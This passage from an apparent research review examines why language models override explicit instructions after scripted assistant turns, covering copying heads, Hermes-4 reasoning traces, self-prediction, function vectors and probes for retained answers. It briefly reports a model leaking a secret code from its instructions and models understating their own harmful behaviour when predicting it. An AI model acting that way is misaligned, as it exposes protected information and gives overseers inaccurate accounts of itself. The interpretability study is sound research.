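| Classify the question | .20 | .17 | .93 |
| Give facts about geography | .42 | .79 | .51 |
| Give facts about animals | .40 | .94 | .73 |
| Average of the eight full-response instructions | .38 | .57 | .70 |

In Gemma and GPT-5.2, having to engage with the question improved compliance only slightly, while varied answers improved it a great deal. Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety protects compliance, which suggests that copying is a cause of the failures on fixed answers.

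Llama showed the opposite pattern. It almost always obeyed the instruction when the scripted answer was one repeated word, and failed much more often when there was no repeated word to copy. Llama 3.1 also complied less on full responses than on fixed answers. Word-for-word copying cannot explain these failures, so a more abstract influence, such as an inferred topic or language, must have caused them.

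The random-facts passages were also longer and more natural than the single words. Length alone may not be enough, because models still failed on sentences of several tokens, such as "The earth is flat". Having the assistant repeat one long passage word for word in every turn would better test whether variety matters.

The results for true and false sentences are also evidence against copying as the whole explanation. *Llama See, Llama Do* finds that false statements in a prompt boost their words more than true ones do. Scripted turns of "The earth is flat" should therefore be harder to override than scripted turns of "The earth is round". That would make compliance lower when the instruction asks for the truth, but it was higher, at 33% against 23%.

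In one experiment, repeating a redefined word could even make the model less likely to choose it. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for example "mouse" as "letter". The model should then choose "mouse" for a sentence about putting a stamp on an envelope and mailing something. Across 870 word pairs, it gave the redefined word an average probability of 59%. That probability fell when a sentence using the word in its ordinary sense came between the instruction and the question. Without the redefinition, such sentences had little effect.

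Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the ordinary use of "mouse" weakened its link with the new meaning. In other combinations, a single sentence reversed the instruction, but the word the model favored was also the one the sentence had repeated, so copying may have contributed. Scripted turns could likewise serve as both evidence about an instruction and text to copy.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found separate attention heads for copying exact tokens and for copying the meanings of words. When they disabled enough of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still copy English words, and it began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat. Both kinds of head would favour "EU" after a run of identical answers. Varied passages about geography give the token-copying heads much less to copy,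 which may be why some models resist these passages better than repeated answers.

Camassa and Shiller attribute the failures on single words to induction heads, citing *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025). But that paper's main finding is that induction heads contribute little when a model learns a task from a few examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling them hurt performance about as much as disabling random heads, as long as the heads that carry function vectors were left on. Disabling the function-vector heads hurt performance far more.

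Copying alone could not solve their tasks, because the answer was not in the prompt. Copying is enough to continue a run of "EU" answers, so induction heads may matter more in that setting. The function-vector heads could also be involved, by encoding "always answer EU" as the task, which would be closer to misidentifying the task than to copying.

Disabling the copying heads in an open model such as Gemma would test this more directly than changing the format. The experiment would have to cover both copying routes and include random heads as a control. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that disabling induction heads reduced repetitive output, but that disabling random heads also reduced it somewhat. A researcher would also need to check whether disabling the heads changed the task the model inferred, as masking early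 heads may have done in the experiments with corrupted examples.

### Three reasoning traces

Hermes-4 70B, an open model from Nous Research, can write out its reasoning before it answers. Doing so raised its compliance from 2% to 68% on fixed answers and from 4% to 60% on full responses. Reasoning can let a model correct a misreading, but it also repeats the instruction close to the answer and separates the answer from the start of the turn, where the scripted answers always came. Camassa and Shiller publish three traces from conversations in which Hermes reasoned and still failed.

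In one of them, the user asks for translations into Russian, but the 43 scripted assistant turns translate into French. Hermes restates the instruction several times and considers whether the assistant has been making a mistake, then concludes that the user "might have intended French" and translates into French. This matches the misidentified-task account and resembles the earlier case in which a model dismissed a statement about the Tower of Hanoi as a typo.

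In another conversation, the instructed answer is "I hate being helpful", but eight scripted turns read "I love being helpful". In its trace, Hermes restates the request correctly and notes that the scripted answers do not comply. It suggests that they occur because the assistant is "programmed to respond positively", and then gives the positive answer itself. Hermes had not misread the request, but the trace contains no decision to obey it. Hermes seems to have drawn a false conclusion about what it could say.

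The persona selection model, described by Claude's developer, Anthropic, could explain this. On this view, a language model can act as if it were simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits shape what it writes. The scripted turns would then be evidence about the Assistant as well as about what the user wants. A language model might understand the request and still conclude that the Assistant would not give the requested answer.

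The remaining trace comes from the "USA" instruction, after eight scripted turns of "EU". Hermes writes that the earlier answers were mistakes and that every answer should be "USA" from now on, then outputs "EU". This fits the suppressed-desire account best, because Hermes writes down the right task and a decision to carry it out, but no reason for the final answer. The stronger tendency is plausibly copying, since every earlier assistant answer had been "EU". The number of mentions alone would not explain the final answer, because "USA" had appeared about as often as "EU" by the end of the trace.

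The compliance scores count all three answers as the same failure, but the traces suggest different causes: a mistake about the user's intention, a mistake about the assistant's abilities, and a decision that did not control the output. Such traces are limited evidence, so these causes are only hypotheses. Looking for "USA" in the layers before the answer, as researchers have done with false demonstrations, would be a stronger test of the third.

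The same output may have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, built pairs of prompts that made small Pythia models repeat the same text. One prompt in each pair was ordinary writing that led the model into a loop, and the other already contained the repeated passage twice. After the ordinary writing, the model's confidence was high from the start and many attention heads supported the repetition. After the other prompt, its confidence was low at first and some heads worked against the repetition.

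Three examples cannot show how common each cause is. Kariyappa and Suh counted similar causes of failure in models given two conflicting instructions. They used the reasoning traces to determine whether the model missed a relevant instruction, chose the wrong one to follow, or chose correctly and still broke it. On tasks about the form of an answer, Qwen3.6-35B failed mostly by choosing the wrong instruction when nothing separated the two. As they added unrelated chat between the instructions, its failures shifted toward missing the relevant one. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety tasks, it had mostly chosen the correct instruction but not followed it.

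A model can fail to carry out a correct choice without a stronger habit overriding it. In one of Kariyappa and Suh's examples, a model noted that its answer must not contain a secret code, then wrote pseudocode describing its instructions and included the code. It may have overlooked that a faithful description would reveal the code. Such an oversight is harder to imagine in Hermes's "USA" trace, where the whole answer was one word.

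### Predicting the next answer

Camassa and Shiller also asked models to predict, just before the last question, whether they would give the instructed answer or continue the pattern. On the fixed-answer instructions, the 13 models predicted compliance in 14.3% of cases and complied in 26.8%. Their predictions were right in 83.5% of cases, but always predicting the pattern would have been right in 73.2%.

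The models that complied most made the largest errors in predicting their own behavior. Llama 3.3 predicted compliance 13.8% of the time but complied 93.1% of the time. Gemma-3 27B, which complied 7% of the time, predicted its own answers almost perfectly.

Gemma's accuracy fits both accounts. A model that thought the task was to answer "EU" would expect to answer "EU". So would a model that knew the user wanted "USA" but saw a transcript in which the assistant never gave that answer. It would be better to ask the model which answer the user wants now. Asking only what the instruction was would not be enough, because a model could remember the instruction and still believe that the user had come to accept "EU".

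The researcher should ask that question in a separate copy of the conversation, because an extra question can change the final answer. Making a prediction lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance from 41% to 14% and raised GPT-5.2's from 10% to 33%, although the changes nearly cancelled out across all the models. A written prediction of "EU" may act as one more example of the pattern, and the mention of "USA" in the question may act as a reminder.

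Models' predictions about themselves may also draw on little knowledge of the particular model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions with their measured behaviour in nine sets of tests. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at .24 on average. Their predictions about capable AI agents in general correlated with their own behaviour at least as well, at .28. Models also tended to understate their own harmful behaviour, whereas the models in the scripted conversations predicted that they would obey less often than they did. They may have done so because the transcript shows the assistant disobeying every time.

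In its "USA" trace, Hermes wrote that it should follow the instruction but then continued the pattern. Llama usually made the opposite error, predicting that it would continue the pattern and then following the instruction. A model's statement about its next answer can therefore be a poor guide to its disposition, so what Hermes wrote is only weak evidence that it was disposed to answer "USA".

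## Reading and transplanting task vectors

Task vectors allow a more direct test than written statements like Hermes's do. Researchers can check whether the instructed task's vector is present during an override, or insert it and see whether the model then follows the instruction.

### How to make a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, captured tasks from prompts that contain examples but no instruction. A prompt for the antonym task might list ten pairs, such as "hot" and "cold", and end with a new word. They kept only prompts for which the model ranked the right answer first. On these they recorded the output of every attention head at the last position, where the model chooses its answer, and averaged it over the n prompts for the task:

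āⱼ = (1/n) · Σₚ aⱼ(p)

Here aⱼ(p) is the output of head j on prompt p.

Most heads contribute little to any given task. To find the ones that matter, Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose:

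effect of head j = P(right answer, with āⱼ in place of aⱼ) − P(right answer)

They averaged this effect over prompts and tasks and chose the heads that scored highest. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they chose 10 of 448 heads. A task's function vector v is the sum of the chosen heads' averages for that task:

v = Σⱼ āⱼ

The chosen heads are the same for every task, and only their averages differ.

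To use the vector, a researcher adds it to the residual stream at the last position of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, first for prompts with only the new word and then for prompts with shuffled examples.

| Model | Word only | Word only, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
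| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only words the model got right when given ten correct examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out. The vector's effect drops sharply when it is added at a late layer. A vector that only made certain words more likely should still work there, so Todd and colleagues infer that the vector starts a computation that later layers have to carry out.

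Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a simpler method. They saved the whole residual stream at one middle layer, at the final arrow of a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". The dummy word "Plum" keeps the real question out of the vector. They then ran the model on just the real question and an arrow, replacing the arrow's activations at that layer with the saved ones. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the examples gave. Without the vector, accuracy was 10% to 20%.

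If the activations at the last position already encode the task "complete the proverb", adding a vector leaves that task in place, whereas replacing the activations deletes it. So if replacing them stops the model from overriding the instruction, the reason could be either that the new task was added or that the old one was removed.

Both kinds of vector can also override a task that the prompt makes clear. Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. From examples alone, the model named the next letter of the alphabet correctly 92% of the time, but with the capitalising vector inserted, it capitalised the letter 77% of the time instead. In two other pairs of tasks, the model did the inserted task 78% and 95% of the time. When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to sentences of the form "The word x can be understood as a synonym for",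 the share of completions containing an antonym rose from 2.4% to 52.7%. An inserted vector can therefore change what a model does even if the model had read its prompt correctly.

### Vectors from instructions

An override starts from an instruction, so a vector made from examples may not be the right one to look for. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, made function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". A larger model wrote candidate instructions for about 50 tasks, and they used the five that worked best for each task. An instruction has no answers to shuffle for a baseline, so they compared it with three kinds of uninformative text: strings of tokens as likely under the model as the instruction, passages of ordinary writing, and instructions for other tasks.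 In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy on inputs with no instruction from below 20% to above 50%.

The instruction vectors came largely from different heads than the example vectors. Of the 20 highest-scoring heads for each method, seven were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher who checked only the heads found with examples could therefore miss a task that the model had taken from an instruction, and wrongly conclude that the model had misread the request. Single heads also had smaller effects for instructions, which suggests that more heads contribute and that even an instruction vector captures only part of the task.

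If a researcher can monitor only one set of attention heads, the heads found with instructions are the better choice. Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors, using either instructions or examples to choose the heads and the other to supply their activations. Heads found with instructions mostly remained useful with activations from examples, and heads found with examples usually did worse with activations from instructions.

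Other methods find more heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* identifies "lexical task heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also represent tasks but hardly overlap with the top 20 function-vector heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their output on task prompts differs from what would be expected based on ordinary text. On a language task, only two of its ten heads matched those found by Todd and colleagues' method, but a vector summed from its heads scored .40, compared with .27 for the vector from Todd and colleagues' heads. A model can therefore represent a task even when one set of heads does not.

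### The repair experiment

These tools can be used to test both accounts on the same set of overrides. The researcher first collects proverbs that the model completes with the familiar ending, such as "fonder", despite an instruction to end with another word. The model must also obey the same instruction on unfamiliar openings. Stroop items could be used instead of proverbs. Hou and colleagues found excessive word reading in 27 of 28 model families, so a researcher could choose a model in which task vectors work well and still expect to find overrides.

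The researcher then makes three vectors. The vector for the instructed task is an average over prompts with unfamiliar openings where the model follows the instruction. The required word changes from prompt to prompt, so the average should represent "end with the word supplied" and the model must still get the word itself from the prompt. The vector for the habitual task comes from requests for the usual ending of a saying, and the third comes from an unrelated task, such as naming capitals. The researcher should not use the overrides in the test to make or tune any of the vectors.

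Before changing anything, the researcher reads which task is active in each override. An average over many prompts is no use for this, but *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes function vectors extracted from a single prompt, by summing the chosen heads' outputs on that prompt alone. Let f be the vector from one override, o the average vector from obedient runs, and n the average from the same openings without the instruction. The strength of the instructed task is then

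s = (f − n)·(o − n) / |o − n|²

This equals 0 when f matches the runs without the instruction and 1 when it matches the obedient runs. The measure also needs checking on proverbs, because a familiar saying may change the activations for reasons unrelated to the task. It should be near 1 for proverbs on which the model obeys and near 0 for proverbs given without the instruction.

How much of the vector to insert is less obvious. Suppose that the instructed task, at its normal strength, adds 6 to the logit of "heavy" relative to "fonder", and that the proverb habit subtracts 8. A model that has understood the instruction then has a margin of −2 and writes "fonder". Adding a second full copy of the instructed task's vector would raise the margin to +4, and the model would write "heavy". The insertion would seem to have corrected a misreading, even though the model already had the right task.

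To avoid this, the researcher can add only the missing part of the vector, (1 − s)·(o − n). This is the whole vector if s is 0 and nothing if s is 1, in which case the override remains. The table compares this intervention with four others. "Purple" is again the matched control word.

| Intervention | Misidentified-task account predicts | Suppressed-desire account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Top up the instructed task's vector to normal strength | s starts near 0, and the top-up produces "heavy" | s starts near 1, so there is little to add and "fonder" remains |
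| Add a random vector as long as the instructed task's | No repair | No repair, unless the vector happens to disturb the habit |
| Add an unrelated task's vector of the same length | The unrelated task or no change | The same, though "heavy" may appear if the vector weakens the habit |
| Raise the logit of "heavy" directly | "Heavy" needs about as large a boost as "purple" | "Heavy" needs a smaller boost than "purple" |
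| Remove the habitual task's vector | No preference for "heavy" over "purple" | "Heavy" wins |

The random vector shows how much effect disruption alone can have. Jiao and colleagues used a similar control in their work on corrupted examples. Masking ten random heads made all four models 4% to 5% worse, while masking the heads they had identified generally helped. An unrelated task's vector is a stricter control because it resembles a real task vector in ways that random numbers do not.

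The direct boost tests whether the task vector does anything beyond making one word more likely. The researcher can set the boost so that it makes "heavy" more likely on unfamiliar openings by the same amount as the full task vector does. If the vector then corrects the model's output on many more proverbs than the boost does, the vector probably also changes which task the model carries out.

Removing the habitual task is harder to interpret because later layers can still read the instruction in the prompt. A model that had misread the request might recover the right task once the wrong one was gone. If the model answers "heavy" after the removal, that supports the suppressed-desire account only if s was near 1 before the removal.

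No published study appears to have run this full design on instruction overrides, but several have run parts of it. Wang copied activations from control prompts into conflicting ones and restored the lost margin, but the activations carried a word's new meaning rather than a task. Rana patched real overrides of banned words, but removed the ban's effect instead of restoring it. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) covers instructions that a model follows with extended reasoning on but breaks with it off, or the reverse. It tries to restore the broken instruction by patching activations, then has the model write the whole response again. This is close to a repair, but the failures come from switching the reasoning mode and need not involve a habitual answer.

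*Weight Patching* (2026) inserted task vectors for six kinds of instruction into the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. The vectors closed part of the gap between that model and its instruction-trained version. Davidson and colleagues found the same when they transferred instruction vectors to three other base models. Because the receiving models had not been trained to follow instructions, these results do not show what would happen in a model that can already follow the instruction but overrides it. The vectors in *Weight Patching* worked best in middle to late layers, later than the point Todd and colleagues used, so a repair experiment would have to choose its layer separately for each model, using prompts with no competing habit.

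### Replication across models

A failed repair is weak evidence if the vector itself does not work. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and Hendel and colleagues' task vectors on 11 simple tasks in up to 36 models, comparing each vector with five worked examples. The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the accuracy the examples produced.

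| Fraction recovered | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, tuned | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

Tuning covered every layer, between 2 and 1,024 heads, and strengths from half to 64 times the normal one. Some failures came from using too few heads. In one version of Mistral 7B, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads. Models trained further after the initial stage did better on average with function vectors and worse with task vectors.

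In a repair experiment, researchers can safely tune the number of heads or the layer, but tuning the vector's strength is a problem because only a repair at normal strength points to a misreading. They should therefore drop any model in which the vector fails at normal strength on prompts that don't trigger a strong habit, even though this excludes many models.

The vectors carry over well to new wordings. The repair depends on this because it moves a vector from unfamiliar openings to proverbs. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, phrased each of 12 tasks eight ways, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". He made a vector from each phrasing and tested it on the other seven in six models, for 4,032 transfers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the antonym vectors produced the correct answer 73.8% of the time on their own phrasing and 74.4% on the others. The largest drop was in English-to-Spanish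 translation, from 83.3% to 65.6%. These figures use the best layer and strength for each case, so they are weak evidence of how well the vectors transfer at normal strength.

Nadaf also found that the geometric similarity of two vectors hardly predicted whether one would work in place of the other. After accounting for the task, similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in success. A vector can point in nearly the right direction and still fail to produce the task, so researchers using a measure like s need evidence that it predicts behaviour on prompts where the right interpretation is clear.

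### When the answer cannot be read

Nadaf expected to find cases in which the logit lens could read the right answer but steering failed to produce it. Only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model fit this pattern. In 10 others, steering worked although the lens could almost never read the right answer at any layer. For naming capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the lens had the right answer among its ten most probable tokens in at most 5.6% of cases.

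In an override, then, "heavy" might not show up in the logit lens even though a small intervention would make the model write it. However, part of the gap Nadaf found between steering and the lens seems to come from scoring. Steering counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, whereas the lens was scored only on the next token. Even after steering, the capital showed up in the lens in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's prediction for the next token, so most steered answers apparently either came later or used a different token from the one scored. The problem is worse for the task of giving a word's first letter, where any output containing the letter counted as correct, so a model could score by repeating the word.

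A more flexible probe, a small neural network, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. Nadaf trained the same kind of probe on shuffled labels to see how well it could do without any link between inputs and answers. For the colours of objects, the original probe had the right colour among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. The probe trained on shuffled labels did at least as well, because there are so few common colours. A probe for overrides, which chooses between only two tasks, needs the same control.

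The effect of steering also varied between models. When Nadaf steered the instruction-trained Mistral towards naming colours, the share of answers the lens could read rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. In the Llama and Gemma cases where the lens had failed, steering barely changed its readings. Using the lens to check whether an inserted task has taken effect would therefore work in only some models.

### Vectors for the wrong task

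A vector can also improve accuracy while carrying a different task from the intended one. Suppose a researcher makes 12 vectors, each meant to move a month forward by a different number of months, from 0 to 11. The vectors for 0, 1 and 11 work, but the other nine only produce a month next to the one in the question. Average accuracy would be 25%, three times the 8% that a model would score by always repeating the month in the question, even though most of the vectors carry the wrong task. Such mistakes are more likely when the examples reuse a few inputs, because several tasks may fit them equally well.

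The vector in the proverb experiment could have a similar problem. It is meant to carry "end with the word supplied", but it might carry "avoid the familiar ending" or "copy a recent word from the prompt". All three could produce "heavy". To tell them apart, the researcher needs prompts on which they give different answers. If the prompt mentions "purple" more recently than "heavy", copying favours "purple". If the instruction asks for the familiar ending, only a vector for avoiding it should stop the model from writing "fonder".

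Some tasks may have no single vector at all. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that an inserted task vector acts like one worked example, blended from all the examples in the original prompt. In the simplified transformers they analyse, one example limits the model to a rule of the form

W = a·bᵀ

This rule turns any input x into a multiple of the fixed vector a. Suppose the task is to swap the members of a pair, turning x into y and y into x. Both would have to be multiples of a, so y = c·x and x = c·y for some number c. Then c² = 1, and y can only be x or −x. A single vector of this kind therefore cannot, in general, swap two things.

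Llama-7B's results largely fit this argument. Its task vector was 91% accurate at converting lowercase letters to uppercase and 99% accurate at the reverse. When the task was to switch a letter to the opposite case, the model was perfectly accurate with ten examples, but the vector was only 55% accurate, usually producing the correct letter in a roughly random case. Replacing words with their opposites was an exception, with 73% accuracy, which fits the special case where y = −x.

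Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models*, found another kind of exception in the same model. The task was to answer 1 for strings of more than five characters and 0 for shorter ones, a rule that no single example can determine. When the strings contained only two different letters, the model answered correctly 78% of the time from examples, compared with 50% for guessing. A vector from the last position gave 57%, and an average over many prompts gave 61%. Copying the activations at the answer position of every example gave 66%. The information about the rule was spread across the prompt.

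Instructions with conditions or exceptions may be spread out in the same way. If inserting one vector at the last position fails to stop the model from overriding such an instruction, the model could still have misread it. The researcher could instead copy activations at the instruction's tokens from a run in which the model obeyed the same instruction, worded identically.

### Correcting or strengthening

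If inserting a sound vector stops the override, it may have given the model a task it lacked or strengthened one it already had. Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem when they added an example vector and an instruction vector together. The combination usually beat either vector alone, which could mean that each supplied something the other lacked. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well. A second copy contains no new information about the task, so at least some of the benefit came from added strength.

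Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found a related effect in a small transformer trained on numerical prediction problems. Each problem had one of four hidden patterns that determined which inputs mattered. Replacing a middle layer's activations with the average for another pattern sharply increased errors. Using the average for the problem's own pattern reduced errors, even after the model had learned to distinguish all four. Early in each problem, when the model had seen few examples, it may not yet have identified the pattern, so the patch could have supplied missing information as well as strengthened what the model already represented.

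Measuring s first removes some of the ambiguity. If s is near 0, the habitual task is at its normal strength, and the top-up works, a misreading is the best explanation. If s is near 1 and only extra strength works, the suppressed-desire account is more likely. A value around 0.5 could mean the model encoded the instruction weakly or was unsure what the user wanted. Han and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma models performed better on tasks that were easier to decode from their activations, so weak encoding is a realistic cause of failure. In their small transformers, patterns that shared some inputs never became fully distinct. "Give the usual ending" and "give a changed ending" are also similar tasks, so a middling s might only reflect their overlap.

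A task signal in heads that the researcher isn't measuring is harder to deal with. The value of s would then be near 0 even though the model had understood the instruction, and the researcher would unknowingly add a second copy of the signal with the top-up. The researcher can check for this using the unfamiliar openings. The model already obeys on these, so adding the full vector can only strengthen the instructed task, which in the earlier numerical example would raise the margin for "heavy" by 6. If the vector only strengthens the task in overrides as well, it should raise the margin by about 6 there too. If it corrects a misreading, it should also remove the 8 that the proverb task was giving to "fonder", raising the margin by about 14 in total.

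This comparison assumes that the effects add up the same way on both kinds of prompt. It also assumes that correcting and strengthening do not both act on a single balance between tasks, although they would in Bigelow and colleagues' equation.

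## Right answers held inside and not given

The repair experiment looks for the instructed task inside a model, while a retained-answer test looks for the instructed answer. Researchers have found many right answers inside models that gave wrong ones. Most of these errors are mistakes in recall or counting on tasks the model seems to have understood, and few are instruction overrides. They therefore show how much a retained answer can prove when no habit competes with an instruction.

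### Pairings that a model fails to report

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, a list that paired eight nouns with eight action words. After 64 random tokens, the prompt repeated one of the nouns, and the model had to give the action word paired with it. The pairings changed on every trial, so no model could know them from training. The researchers counted whichever of up to 25 action words had the highest logit as the model's answer.

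They trained a probe on each model's residual stream at the last position of the prompt and applied it to new trials. A random choice among the eight listed words would be right 12.5% of the time. On trials the models got wrong, the probe identified the right word 32.1% of the time on average, 19.6 percentage points above that baseline (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6). The average covers 14 models and excludes the two most accurate, which made too few errors to measure.

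A score above the baseline does not mean that the model had the right word and withheld it. Suppose the activations narrow the choice to two words and favour neither. The model picks one and is wrong half the time. A probe that chooses between them independently will then find the right word on half of the model's errors. In four models, however, the probe found the right word on more than half of the errors, reaching 65% in OPT-1.3B. An even split cannot explain this, so in those models the activations usually favoured the right word over the one the model gave.

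The probe might also have detected only which words were in the list, or which came last. To check, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list and its order fixed and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe that detected only presence or recency would give the same reading every time and score 12.5%. The probe's reading matched the queried noun's word about half the time, 37.1 points above that baseline. This check covers all trials, including those the model got right. In a replication with four pairs and no random tokens, changing only the queried noun made the probe read the new noun's word 73% to 87% of the time and the old noun's word 10% to 13% of the time.

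They then used the probe to correct the models. For each action word, they averaged the activations from trials on which that word was the right answer. When the probe and the model disagreed, they added a vector pointing from the average for the model's word to the average for the probe's word. The vector was half as long as the residual stream vector it was added to, and choosing it did not require the correct label for that trial. This steering raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by 16.8 points on average (95% interval 6.6 to 28.0). The table covers six of the eight models, and its last three columns show the share of wrong trials that each kind of vector corrected.

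| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Towards the probe's word | Random direction | Towards the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 7% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 18% | 100% |

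The random vectors had the same length, so the direction of the push mattered. But the experiment does not show that the retained signal would have produced the right answer by itself. The probe predicted a word, and the intervention added a vector for that word to the residual stream. When the prediction was right, this vector was identical to the correct-word vector. Pushing towards the right answer can also repair an error when the probe fails to detect that answer. In OLMo-2-7B, the correct-word vector repaired 96% of errors and the probe's vector 63%, so in about a third of all errors the probe predicted the wrong word and the correct-word vector still worked.

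In DeepSeek-Coder, even the correct-word vector fixed only 18% of errors, which suggests that the steering affected too little of what determined the output. In a separate run with eight pairs, adding the probe's reading to the prompt as text raised the model's accuracy from 28% to 69%.

The test closest to an instruction override used pairings that a later instruction replaced. On trials the model got wrong, the probe's accuracy stayed close to its baseline, at 31% in Pythia-1.4B. The same happened when a pairing applied only within a stated part of the text (28%). Spelling out the replacement rule did not help the model, whose accuracy was 22% with the rule and 25% without it. So when these models failed to apply an update, a linear probe mostly could not find the updated answer. A model that overlooks a change to its instructions may therefore lack the new answer, rather than represent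 it internally without outputting it, although the information could also be at another position or in a form that the probe cannot read.

### The right task and the wrong word

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, found stronger readings in a similar test. Their prompts assign one word to a first key and another word to a second key, with filler text after each, and then ask for the first key's word. The researchers distinguish gating errors, where the model's most probable next token is not one of about 50 candidate words, from binding errors, where the model gives the wrong candidate word.

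With 256 tokens of filler, 64% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors were binding errors. On those trials, a probe on the last layer recovered the right word 73.9% of the time, against about 2% by chance. A probe halfway through the network recovered it only 8% of the time. This was the easiest of four settings, and in the others the last-layer probe scored between 12% and 39%. With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct pairing every 128 tokens raised the number of right answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The repetition puts a fresh copy near the question, so it may have supplied the word again rather than helped the model output one it still held.

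These models appear to know the task. Every prompt in the noun test has the same form, most of the models answer better than chance, and nothing in the prompt or in training favors a different task. According to the gating check, the model was at least about to give the right kind of answer in most of its errors. With no rival task, the model attempts the one it was given and retrieves the wrong word. A right answer can therefore remain inside a model without any suppressed desire, and finding "heavy" in the activations behind "fonder" would not be enough to establish such a desire.

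Another of Karim and colleagues' tests comes closer to a conflict. A single key receives three values in turn, and the question asks for the first. The latest value is the natural answer, since a new assignment normally replaces the old one. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right 7% of the time, and the probe found the first value on 35% of the model's binding errors. The model could have made some of these errors by misreading the question as asking for the current value. The probe cannot detect such misreadings, because its training labels were always the first value and it looks for that value whatever question the model is answering.

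### Answers that lead and then lose

Other studies follow the right answer from layer to layer. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as labelling the sentiment of a sentence, with the labels systematically swapped. GPT-J labelled new items correctly 65.5% of the time after correct examples and 37.4% after swapped ones, averaged over 14 datasets. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised accuracy after swapped examples to 47.7% and barely changed accuracy after correct ones. Removing five attention heads, which attended to the false labels of similar examples and promoted them, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped examples.

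Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking because they think the model has the right answer internally but imitates the wrong one. They tested whether the model had merely learned new names for the classes. If it had, neutral labels should give the same pattern. But when they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one dataset, the early layers no longer did better than chance. The early layers were therefore relying partly on the labels' usual meaning.

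However, forty consistent examples are good evidence that the user wants the labels swapped. If so, the swapped label is the requested answer and the true label is the habitual one. The true label leads in the middle layers, but the swapped label overtakes it by the end. This is the opposite of an instruction override, in which the habitual answer displaces the requested one. The true label may lead early only because familiar associations take fewer layers to compute than a rule inferred from the prompt.

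A similar pattern appears when a supplied text contradicts what a model learned in training. Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, tracked the right answer through the model's layers in 500 such cases. In 282 of them, the right answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final answer. It lost its lead after the middle layers in 154 cases and at the last layer in 128. They acknowledge that some of these changes may be legitimate steps in reasoning. Another word from the same text could also rank first at some layer simply because the text contains it and the network has many layers, and they report no comparison with such a word.

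Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word, with answers from one to three. The models' accuracy was close to chance, but probes on the word's last token recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time at most layers. The probes could still recover it when the model went on to answer wrongly. At the position where Qwen2.5-3B answers, the probe's accuracy fell below 80%.

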